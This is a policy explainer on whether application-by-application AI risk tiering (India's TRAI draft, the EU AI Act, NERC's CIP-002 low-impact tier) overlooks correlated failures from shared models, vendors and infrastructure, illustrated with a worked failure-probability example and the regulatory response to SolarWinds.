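# Do application-by-application AI risk tiers miss correlated failures in shared infrastructure?

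## What severity tiers and correlated failures are

A severity tier is a grade for how much harm a system could cause if it failed. It determines which duties the system's owner must meet. Several recent AI rules, including the European Union's AI Act, use such tiers and mostly assign them one application at a time. An application here means one use of AI by one organisation, such as a bank's loan-scoring tool or a phone company's customer chatbot.

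Applications from different companies often share components, such as a large language model, a data centre or a vendor's updates, and a fault in one of these can affect every application that uses it. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Per-application tiering grades each use of AI without counting how many other uses depend on the same component. It may therefore correctly rate each of a hundred applications as minor, even though all hundred can fail at the same time.

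### Why regulators use tiers, and what goes into one

Companies spend money to meet regulatory duties, and somebody has to check that they do. If every chatbot needed the same assessments as the software that routes emergency calls, operators and inspectors would spend most of their effort on systems that can do little damage. Tiers let regulators impose heavy duties on a few systems and light ones on the rest. In India, according to dig.watch's *Trusted Connections*, the telecom regulator's earlier recommendations favored self-regulation for low-risk uses of AI and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. Scarce capacity is a practical concern there. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists shortages of money and trained staff, and the burden of sifting redundant data, among the obstacles to reporting AI failures.

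On 30 October 2026 the same regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), proposed a fuller scheme in draft guidelines that would require operators to class every AI system they use as high, medium or low risk. A system that manages network traffic could rank as high-risk because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service across an area, while a chatbot for routine customer queries may rank lower (Kumar, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, 2026). The grade would depend on a system's significance to networks and services, its financial and operational outcomes and its potential effects on consumers (EconoTimes, *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities*, 2026). Each company would grade its own systems under a policy approved by its board. TRAI asked for comments by 27 November and set no date for a final decision, so the draft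 is not yet binding.

All of these inputs describe one system inside one company. EconoTimes does not list the number of other operators running the same model as a factor, and an operator grading its own chatbot would seldom know that number anyway. TRAI is aware of the general problem. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, warned in September 2026 that more intelligence in networks must not create new single points of failure. Agarwal and Nene had earlier raised a similar concern that faults in AI-based equipment could cause large outages where a few vendors dominate the market.

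The draft does address suppliers in one way: operators would stay accountable for the results of AI they buy from others, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* reports. This gives each operator a reason to pick a reliable vendor, but not to avoid the one everybody else has picked. A vendor with many customers may well look like the safer purchase.

TRAI also proposes a separate scale that rates incidents as critical, high, moderate or low. Operators would report critical and high-severity incidents to the regulator and keep their own records of the others. Free Press Journal notes that TRAI has not yet defined the criteria. If each operator judges an incident by the trouble it caused its own customers, a fault in a shared model that breaks twenty chatbots could be recorded as twenty moderate incidents, none of which would be reported to TRAI.

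Tiers can take different forms even within one country. CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, issued AI security audit guidelines with four tiers in November 2026. Its requirements for high-risk and critical systems make no exception for small firms or startups, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). It is a separate question whether many small companies with seemingly harmless systems deserve more attention when they all depend on one supplier.

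### Three events that look alike from outside

Suppose the mobile networks of two companies, A and B, go down on the same afternoon. This could happen in three quite different ways.

In a common-mode failure, which engineers also call a common-cause failure, several systems fail in the same way at about the same time because of one shared cause. For example, both companies might use the same vendor's model to route traffic. If the vendor sends out a faulty update, both networks could start to misroute calls at about the same time.

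In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next one to fail. Here the two companies use unrelated software. A's network goes down, its customers' phones roam onto B's network, and the extra load brings B's network down too.

The third possibility is coincidence, where failures happen close together in time but share no cause. For example, A's traffic model mispredicts the crowd at a festival, and an hour later a technician at B loads the wrong configuration file. With enough networks and enough time, this will happen occasionally.

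The cases differ in what would have kept B up. If A had stayed up, B would have stayed up in the cascade but not in the common-mode failure or the coincidence. If the vendor's update had been sound, B would have stayed up only in the common-mode failure. The remedies therefore differ too. Buying from different vendors protects A and B against the bad update but not against the roaming load. A cap on roaming traffic limits that load but doesn't protect against the bad update. Little can be done about coincidence except to make each network more reliable, which is already the aim of ordinary per-application duties.

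Common-mode failures and cascades both make failures correlated, and people often confuse them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the propagation of errors separately from "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks in networks of AI systems. It also observes that errors which may be acceptable in isolation could compound in a network, which is the cascade version of the concern about tiers. A single event can involve both mechanisms, as when a shared fault takes down three phone networks and their displaced customers then overload a fourth that runs on different software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concerns far larger disasters, but its rule applies equally well here: an initial failure and its spread each need their own explanation, because evidence for one step does not establish the whole path.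 A log showing that forty systems stopped within a minute therefore does not prove a cascade without evidence of which failure caused which.

### A hundred operators, two worlds

A small calculation shows what a grade can miss. Take 100 operators, each with one AI tool that fails on 1% of days.

In the first world, the tools fail independently. The chance that exactly k tools fail on a given day is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tools out of 100. Adding this up from k = 10 to k = 100 gives the chance of ten or more failures in a day, which is about 7.6 in 100 million. Such a day would happen about once every 36,000 years.

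In the second world, all 100 tools run on the same model, which causes half of each tool's failures. The model fails on 0.5% of days, or one day in 200, and all 100 tools fail when it does. The other half of each tool's failures still happen separately. Nuclear engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, which is 0.5 here.

| | Independent failures | Half of failures from a shared model |
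|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each tool | 1% of days | 1% of days |
| Average number of tools down per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no tool down | 37% | 60% |
| Days with ten or more tools down | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 200 |

An operator that studied only its own records could not tell which of the two worlds it was in, because its tool fails 1% of the time in both. The world with the shared model looks calmer from day to day because it has far more days with no failures anywhere, but a little under twice a year everything fails on the same day.

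The figure of one half is a generous assumption, but the result does not depend on it. If only one failure in a hundred came from the shared model, all 100 tools would fail together once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. That is still some 1,300 times as often as a day with ten failures would occur if the tools failed independently. The calculation does assume that a fault in the model stops every tool for the day. Operators that run an older version of the model, or keep a simple fallback, would avoid some of the disruption.

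### Whether the grade changes, and whether it should

Under a given tiering scheme, would any grade change if the failures came from a shared cause instead of separate ones? If not, is that a defect in the scheme, or should another rule cover shared causes?

In the example, a scheme that grades each tool only on how often it fails and how much harm its failures do has the same inputs in both worlds, so it must give the same grades. Measuring each tool better would not help, because the missing information is about how the tools fail together. To detect the difference, the scheme would need another input, such as the name of the underlying model or the number of other users who depend on that model.

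The second is harder, because it depends on how harm adds up. On average, one tool is down per day in both worlds. If 100 failures on one day do as much harm as 100 failures spread over 100 days, total harm is the same and the grades have missed nothing important. Customer chatbots may be close to this, because a customer who cannot get an answer from one operator's chatbot gains nothing from another operator's chatbot working. Network traffic is different, because a person whose network is down can borrow a phone from a neighbour on another network, unless that network is down too. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of tools that fail on the same day, so that ten failures together do a hundred times the harm of one. The average daily harm in the world with the shared model is then about 25 times that in the independent world.

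Even where harm piles up in this way, the tier is arguably the wrong place to deal with it. A tier sets the duties of the company that uses the system, and that company controls neither the shared model nor its rivals' purchases. Moving every small application into a higher tier because of its supplier would bring back the regulatory burden that tiers exist to avoid, and auditing a hundred chatbots separately might never reach the fault in the model. On this view, a regulator should leave the tiers alone and supervise the supplier. The opposing argument is that tiers affect what regulators inspect. If all the applications on a model sit in the lowest tier, and that tier means self-regulation, inspectors have no reason to look at the model unless a separate rule gives them one. Leaving correlated failures out of the tiers therefore matters only in countries that lack such a rule or don't apply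 it to the right suppliers.

### How much is known about reliance on a few models

People often state the worry that the real world resembles the second column of the table with more confidence than the evidence supports. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with contributions from more than 100 experts, states it firmly in the heading "Widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure", but the text under that heading mixes observation with inference.

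Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, which together affect billions of users. In an accompanying chart, 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 come from the United States and 24.2% from China. The chart counts models by where developers built them, but the risk of correlated failure depends on how many hospitals or banks rely on the same model, which the chart doesn't measure.

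The rest is mostly reasoning from that observation. Bengio and colleagues write that when many applications run on one model, its faults can propagate to all of them, and a single vulnerability can therefore spread harm across several sectors at once. This deduction is sound as far as it goes, but the passage gives no rate for such events and describes no case of one. The word "propagate" also suggests a cascade, whereas a fault that reaches many applications through a shared model is a common-mode failure. Bengio and colleagues add, more tentatively, that models from separate developers may share weaknesses too, because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, buying from a different vendor protects less than it appears to. This is the most testable part of the passage, because researchers can measure how far the errors of different models overlap, and some have done so.

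Others have stressed the same danger without quantifying it. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, treats exposure to common models and shared cloud services as the central challenge for international governance. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

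Bengio and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are used in so many sectors that developers and regulators find it difficult to know the full range of applications a model supports. A regulator who wanted to add "number of dependent users" to the inputs of a grade would first have to find out that number, and at present the companies that use a model, the vendors in between and the developer each have only part of the information needed.

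## The EU AI Act's classification of AI in infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act contains two sets of rules relevant to shared AI components. One grades uses of AI by risk, including those in power grids, water supply and data centres. The other covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which developers can build into many applications. The number of businesses using a model can affect how the Act regulates it as a general-purpose model, but does not affect the risk grade of AI used in infrastructure.

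### How an infrastructure system becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's requirements apply to systems in its high-risk tier. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs and technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. Article 6(1) places in this tier AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of electricity, gas, water or heating.

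The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, grades the system by its intended purpose before it goes on sale. Regulators can infer that purpose from manuals, technical documents and advertising. An EU provider grades a product once for all its customers and usually has some idea how many there are, whereas under the Indian draft each operator would grade its own systems.

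Much then depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. The older definition also covered both cases, which *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with lifts. AI that monitors cable wear and shuts the lift down has a safety purpose. AI that controls how fast the doors close does not, but it still qualifies because it could injure someone if it malfunctioned. AI that only chooses the order in which the lift stops at floors is not a safety component.

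The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

Article 6(3) provides an exception for systems on the Annex III list. A provider can take its system out of the high-risk tier if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
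- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

The exception is never open to systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the four conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of how much risk a system poses. The exception seldom matters for infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that a system that directly protects a power grid or a water main does more than the minor supporting tasks the exception covers.

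### The Commission's draft and its examples

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald count three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

1. Its provider intends it as a safety component.
2. The intended use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. The operator using it is a "critical entity", meaning that a national government has designated it under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

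The Commission reads the safety-component condition narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevent physical harm to people or damage to property. The table lists some of the draft's examples.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; optimising the network for customers' needs |
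| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing how traffic is managed |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply system | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; forecasting grid imbalances; monitoring for cyberattacks |

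Some of these exclusions concern tools that many operators could plausibly buy from the same vendor. Demand forecasting is excluded because, in the Commission's view, separate systems handle the core safety functions. That is reasonable for one forecast at one operator, but an error in a shared tool pushes all its users in the same direction, while errors from different tools partly cancel out. Security monitoring is excluded because the Act separates cybersecurity components from safety components, although a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers in July 2024.

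One example is an AI system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, perhaps fifteen minutes at a time. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply. It still puts the system outside the high-risk tier, citing a "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm".

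That conclusion may no longer hold after the July amendment. In its infrastructure chapter, the Commission recognises only systems with a protective function and does not use the failure route, though it uses that route for consumer products. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, which is high-risk because a failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The amendment now puts the failure route into Article 6. If a blackout endangers health, and a bad forecast can cause a blackout, a provider can no longer rely on a forecasting system's purpose alone to keep it out of the high-risk category. It is still unclear how direct the connection between the failure and the harm must be.

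### Status and dates

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines by early December 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final text will not be binding, but Simon and colleagues expect it to influence how national regulators interpret and enforce the Act.

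The duties have not started. The July amendment moved the start date for Annex III uses, including infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed both because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were late.

Systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. Under the amendment's preamble, once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model with no new duties. A vendor with a single customer in November 2027 could therefore add a hundred private grid operators as customers in 2028 and remain exempt. However, vendors often update AI products, and a significant design change would end the exemption.

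### The missing count

None of these steps depends on how many operators use the same system. The same definition, conditions and exception apply whether a provider has one customer or two hundred. A few parts of the scheme come close to counting operators, but they measure something else.

The critical-entity condition comes closest to addressing concentration. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, governments decide whether an incident at an operator would be seriously disruptive using factors such as how many people use its service, its market share, which other sectors depend on it and whether alternatives exist. These are good measures of concentration, but they apply to the operator, not to its AI supplier. If a hundred small water companies each serve 5,000 people and all use one vendor's pressure-control system, a single fault could affect half a million people. Under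 the draft, the system would be high-risk at one large designated company, but not at any of these small companies if no government has designated them.

Small operators may still get some protection. Designated operators can require high-risk compliance in their contracts without telling vendors about their status, and a vendor that sells to both designated and small operators might well build one compliant version for everyone. Small operators benefit only where at least one large customer asks for compliance.

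The draft also requires a provider to classify several AI systems as one if they jointly influence a single decision, so that the provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. Correlated failures usually involve the reverse arrangement, in which many separate decisions depend on one component.

In its draft, the Commission advises providers to consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm. This makes sense if the backup fails independently, but the Commission doesn't advise providers to check whether the backup runs on the same model or in the same data centre as the main system. A provider could therefore count a backup as protection even if it would fail along with the main system.

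When the Commission decides whether to add a use such as grid forecasting to the list in Annex III, Article 7 requires it to consider, among other factors, how widely the AI system is used or is likely to be used and how many people it could harm. But breadth of use is not a factor when a provider applies the existing list to its own product.

The failure route, which covers systems whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety, may also allow a broader reading. If "failure" means the failure of one installation at one operator, a forecasting tool at a small company will rarely qualify, because reserves elsewhere on the grid can compensate for its errors. But a provider classifies a product, and the European Union's amendment itself distinguishes a type and model of system from its individual units, so one could argue that the relevant failure is a fault in the product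 that affects every site at once. The Commission could adopt this reading in its final guidelines without changing the law. Nothing in the May draft suggests that it plans to, and the critical-entity condition would still exclude products used only by small operators.

### The rules for general-purpose models

The other set of rules covers general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. It took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

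The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model, and it must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

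Under Article 51, a model can enter this class by having such capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The provider can try to rebut that presumption. Alternatively, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

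- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on tests of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
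- the number of registered end-users.

The last two criteria contain the kind of number that the infrastructure test lacks, but they have limited force. Training computation has no fixed relation to how many businesses depend on a model, so the presumption covers a frontier model with ten customers but not a small model with thousands, which needs a decision by the Commission. The threshold of 10,000 is also high for infrastructure. The EU has roughly 2,500 electricity distribution companies, so a model could serve all of them and still fall far short of it. A count of users also doesn't show whether they could keep working without the model.

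A model built for one kind of task is not a general-purpose model under the Act, however many operators share it. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission gave models of weather patterns or physical systems as an example of those too narrow to qualify. A model trained only to forecast electricity demand would very likely be excluded for the same reason. It could become the standard tool of Europe's grid operators without being classified as high-risk under the May draft or as posing a systemic risk under Article 51.

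### Ordinary malfunction or dangerous capabilities

A widely used language model can cause trouble through ordinary faults, such as an update that makes it misread meter data or an outage that lasts a day. It is not obvious from the text of the systemic-risk rules whether they cover such events.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which suggests that it doesn't cover outages. If a model goes offline and five thousand businesses stop work, the harm comes from their dependence on it. A weaker model with the same customers would have caused the same disruption, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. Calling it "specific" because those capabilities led businesses to depend on the model would stretch the word.

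Other parts of the Act do consider risks that extend beyond a single application. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its impact as well as its capabilities. The preamble gives disruptions of critical sectors as an example of systemic risk and lists a model's reliability among the factors that influence it. It also refers to an event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city or field of activity.

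Article 55 offers limited protection for continuity of service. It requires providers to evaluate their models, including by testing them as an attacker would, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats. It sets no standard for availability and does not require providers to offer customers a fallback. The reporting duty also excludes many outages, because the Act counts a disruption to infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". An outage that ends after six hours would probably not qualify unless it also caused, for example, a death or serious damage to property.

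The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into detailed commitments that providers can choose to sign. It names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code cites risks to critical sectors or infrastructure as an example and lists unreliable performance as a possible source of risk. A signatory could therefore study what would happen if its model malfunctioned for thousands of customers at once, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, could press it to do so. But the thresholds, tests and safeguards that providers have developed are mostly about the four named risks. On balance,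 these rules mainly address dangerous capabilities, and how far they address mass malfunction depends on how the AI Office uses them.

The Code also has limited legal force. According to the European Parliament, only harmonised standards can give a provider a presumption of legal compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### The defence from other laws

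A defender of the Act can reply that the high-risk tier exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while other laws are meant to keep electricity, water and phone networks running. If the AI Act did this too, operators would face the same duties twice. The Commission follows this division in its draft. It accepts that a traffic-analysis tool may affect the availability of services, but places it outside the tier because the tool does not directly protect physical safety.

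The defence is good, but the Act's preamble complicates it. According to Recital 55, the infrastructure category exists because failures could endanger life and health "at large scale" and appreciably disrupt social and economic activities. Preventing such disruption was therefore part of the reason for the category, even if the Commission now interprets it mainly in terms of physical harm.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive, both from 2022, contain much of the EU's law on keeping essential services running. The first gave governments until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which must assess the risks to their services, prepare to recover from incidents and consider alternative supply chains. It exempts digital infrastructure from most of these duties and leaves it largely to NIS2, a cybersecurity law that covers mainly medium-sized and large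 organisations in important sectors. NIS2 requires them to manage risks to their computer systems, plan for business continuity and disaster recovery, and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. A failed update that makes a service unavailable can count as an incident, even if no attack was involved.

Both laws therefore protect a grid operator's customers even when the AI that failed was in the lowest tier. If forty operators each keep a manual procedure for when their forecasting tool stops, a failure at their shared vendor does much less harm.

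### How far those laws reach a model vendor

Neither the Critical Entities Resilience Directive nor NIS2 has a category for AI model vendors, so coverage depends on how the vendor delivers its model. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive's list of essential digital services, which the European Commission reproduces in its draft, includes cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks and internet exchange points. NIS2 covers similar services and adds companies that manage other businesses' computer systems.

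A vendor that runs a model on its own servers and sells access over the internet may count as a cloud provider under NIS2, which defines cloud computing broadly enough to include software delivered as a service. This reading is plausible, but the directive does not mention AI models. If it is correct, a vendor based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative there. If the vendor rents its servers from a large cloud company, that company is clearly covered, but its duties concern the servers and not the quality of the model's answers. A vendor that licenses software for operators to run on their own machines probably falls outside NIS2, unless it also manages those machines.

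NIS2 lets governments extend the directive to organisations below the usual size if a disruption of their service could pose a significant systemic risk, but only if they are a type of organisation the directive already lists. A small vendor of installed forecasting software could not be covered this way, even if half of Europe's grid operators relied on it.

Most of the pressure on such a vendor has to come from its customers. NIS2 requires each operator to consider the security of its direct suppliers, including the vulnerabilities specific to each one. Forty operators can each do this conscientiously and still all approve the same vendor. The developer of the vendor's model may also be too far up the supply chain to count as a direct supplier.

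One provision, Article 22 of NIS2, does cover risks across operators. Under it, national authorities can work with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to assess a critical technology supply chain. The directive's preamble suggests choosing supply chains by how heavily organisations rely on a product or service, whether alternatives exist and how well the chain withstands disruption. These are also the right criteria for assessing a shared model. A similar joint EU assessment of 5G networks in 2019 warned about dependence on a single equipment supplier. Article 22 assessments are optional and create no duties for the vendor, but operators must take the results into account when managing their own risks. In finance, a separate EU law called DORA goes further by putting critical technology suppliers under direct oversight.

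## The North American grid's low-impact category

Power companies in North America have graded their grid computers by severity for about ten years, and most of those systems fall in the lowest tier, called low impact. The organisation that runs the scheme has examined whether this tier overlooks failures that happen together. It concluded that the grades were right for each system on its own, but that an attack on many low-impact systems at once could disrupt an entire regional grid.

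The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico. In the United States, its standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's scheme grades computers by what they control, whether or not they use AI.

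### How CIP-002 assigns a tier

CIP-002, one of NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, covers computer systems whose loss or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes and sorts them into high, medium and low impact. Early versions let each company decide which of its assets were critical and imposed no duties for the rest. Version 5 set the same criteria for all companies and required some basic protection for every system. According to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), this brought "literally millions" of devices under the rules.

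| Tier | Some of the systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| High | Systems at control centres that oversee the reliability of a wide area, or that balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| Medium | Shared systems that could disrupt at least 1,500 MW of generation at one plant; systems at transmission facilities of 500 kilovolts (kV) or more; systems that automatically cut off at least 300 MW of demand in an emergency |
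| Low | Systems at all other control centres, substations and generators on the high-voltage grid |

A substation operating between 200 and 499 kV gets 700 points for each line below 300 kV and 1,300 for each higher-voltage line. Its systems are medium impact if it connects to at least three other substations and its total exceeds 3,000 points. Three 345 kV lines exceed that threshold with 3,900 points, but four 230 kV lines total only 2,800.

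The 1,500 MW threshold for power plants is the most relevant here because it accounts for shared components. It represents the average reserve that grid operators must hold against a sudden loss of generation. Suppose a plant has two 800 MW units. If each has its own control system, one failure removes 800 MW and both systems are low impact. If one control system runs both units, a failure could remove 1,600 MW, and that system is medium impact. NERC reports that many companies responded to this rule by splitting their control networks so that no single fault could stop too many units.

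However, the rule applies to each plant separately. Ten 400 MW plants in different places might all use the same vendor's controller, and each controller would be low impact even though the plants together produce 4,000 MW. Once a network is split, two identical controllers on the separate parts no longer count as a shared system, although the same bug could stop both.

### From a supply-chain study to SolarWinds

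Companies must protect high- and medium-impact systems individually, and for some duties device by device. For low-impact systems, they need only a site-by-site security plan covering staff awareness, physical and electronic access, incident response, and portable devices such as laptops and USB sticks. NERC defends this by saying that "a focus on everything is a focus on nothing". One drawback is that site-level plans don't produce the list of products needed to find a component that hundreds of sites share.

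In August 2017 NERC's board adopted rules on how companies buy equipment and software for high- and medium-impact systems, and asked for a study of whether low-impact systems needed something similar. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, did part of that study. *Supply Chain Risk Assessment* (Rasche, Whitney and Sooter, 2018) found that 992 of the 1,262 companies with grid computer systems (79%) had only low-impact ones. The new purchasing rules did not apply to these companies.

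Many of these companies probably buy from the same vendors. Two vendors had half the market for substation networking equipment, and Microsoft Windows had 87% of the operating system market. But no vendor had more than 20% of the market for remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between field equipment and control rooms. These shares cover the whole industry, so they don't show how many low-impact sites use a given product.

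Rasche and colleagues saw that this challenged a scheme that grades each asset separately. They argued that if a large vendor unknowingly shipped a compromised product, the combined effect on many low-impact systems could equal that of compromising a single high- or medium-impact one. They called this a "common-mode vulnerability" and recommended counting the products in use and modeling the effects of a compromise.

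NERC then used its legal power to demand data from the companies. Its staff found that the vast majority of low-impact generating sites produced less than 500 MW, and that most low-impact substations had only one or two large lines. An attack on one site would usually stay local, but an attacker who controlled many sites could affect a whole interconnection, one of the four large grids that each run at a single shared frequency. In February 2020 the board endorsed a limited response covering vendors' remote connections to low-impact sites, which led to a standard called CIP-003-9. *Risk 4 Supply Chain Compromise*, from MRO, the regional grid body for the Midwest, notes that the standard's duties are narrower than the supply-chain rules for the higher tiers.

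Three months later, the board adopted a change to CIP-002 that would have allowed more control centres to count as low impact. Then, on 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, a SolarWinds program that many organisations used to manage their networks. Orion needs broad access to the networks it manages, so an attacker who controlled it could watch traffic and take over other systems. A power company that had never installed Orion could still be exposed through a supplier that used it.

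In February 2021 the board withdrew its change to CIP-002, saying that recent events called for caution about placing more systems in the lowest tier. It also ordered a review of whether that tier's criteria were right.

### Low impact alone, high impact together

The review team's October 2022 report concluded that low-impact systems, taken individually, are "truly low impact". Engineers design the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, because lightning strikes and failed bearings regularly take lines and generators out of service. If a hacker trips a line, the grid loses no more than it would if lightning had tripped it.

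The team also concluded that a coordinated attack on multiple low-impact systems, whoever owns them, could have a medium or higher impact.

Ten of the team's fifteen members came from associations of utilities and grid operators, whose members would have had to pay if more systems had moved up a tier. This is a reason to scrutinize the first conclusion, but the argument for it is sound. The team reached its second conclusion by reasoning about the size of the sites and how an attacker could reach them. It described no actual attack of this kind and did not estimate how many sites an attacker would need. Four 400 MW plants would exceed the 1,500 MW threshold, though disturbing a whole interconnection would probably take more.

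### A higher baseline

The team proposed stronger requirements for low-impact systems instead of changing NERC's criteria to move some of them up to medium. No particular low-impact system stands out as dangerous, but any of them could be part of a coordinated attack, so a change that captured the risk might have moved most of the tier. Other tiering schemes could also strengthen the requirements for their lowest tier.

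The result was the standard CIP-003-11. It adds three controls for low-impact sites that outside networks can reach:

- A company must authenticate users before they enter a network that contains low-impact systems.
- It must protect passwords and other login details while they travel between a remote user and the site.
- It must detect malicious traffic to and from the site. CIP-003-9 required this only for traffic from vendors.

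All three measures make it harder for an attacker to move from one site to many. Before this, a company could let remote users into a low-impact network without checking who they were. The team also noted that no rule required a second proof of identity beyond a password, but it did not recommend one.

FERC approved CIP-003-11 on 19 March 2026 in Order No. 918, published in the Federal Register (2026). Companies have about three years to comply, until July 2029, more than eight years after the SolarWinds disclosure. FERC estimates that 1,673 companies will each spend about $15,000 on paperwork over three years, or $25 million in total. It expects the 406 small companies among them to spend a further $19,000 each to put the controls in place. Companies will pay these modest sums whether or not an attacker would target their sites.

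The review team had also identified a gap closer to the problem of shared components. Companies do not have to assess the risks of products they buy for low-impact systems. The team gave the example of different products in many locations that contain the same code. Without checks at the time of purchase, it noted, companies depend on detecting a compromise after it has happened. Even so, the team recommended only a voluntary guideline, because checking every low-impact purchase would be expensive and nobody yet knew how well the existing rules worked in the higher tiers.

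### The dispute over detection without response

Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new standard was too weak to approve as it stood. Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and argued that intruders can stay in a network and spread if nobody has to act on an alert. He wanted a requirement to respond to alerts, a faster timetable, help for small utilities, and regional centres where companies would defend their systems together. Ravnitzky asked for deadlines for responding and for barriers inside networks to stop attackers from using a low-impact system to reach a more important one.

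FERC had raised much the same concern in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2025), the proposal that preceded the order. FERC observed that a company would not have to respond to a compromise of its low-impact systems or reduce the risk of one. It gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which had kept unauthorised access to the control network of a small public utility.

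In the final order, FERC declined to add a duty to respond. It noted that companies must already have an incident response plan for low-impact systems, and it considered it reasonable for NERC to begin with access and detection. In a January 2026 roadmap, NERC had also recommended better guidance on response plans, and FERC encouraged NERC to include timelines. FERC also declined to order a new study of threats to low-impact systems, because NERC's existing work covered the subject.

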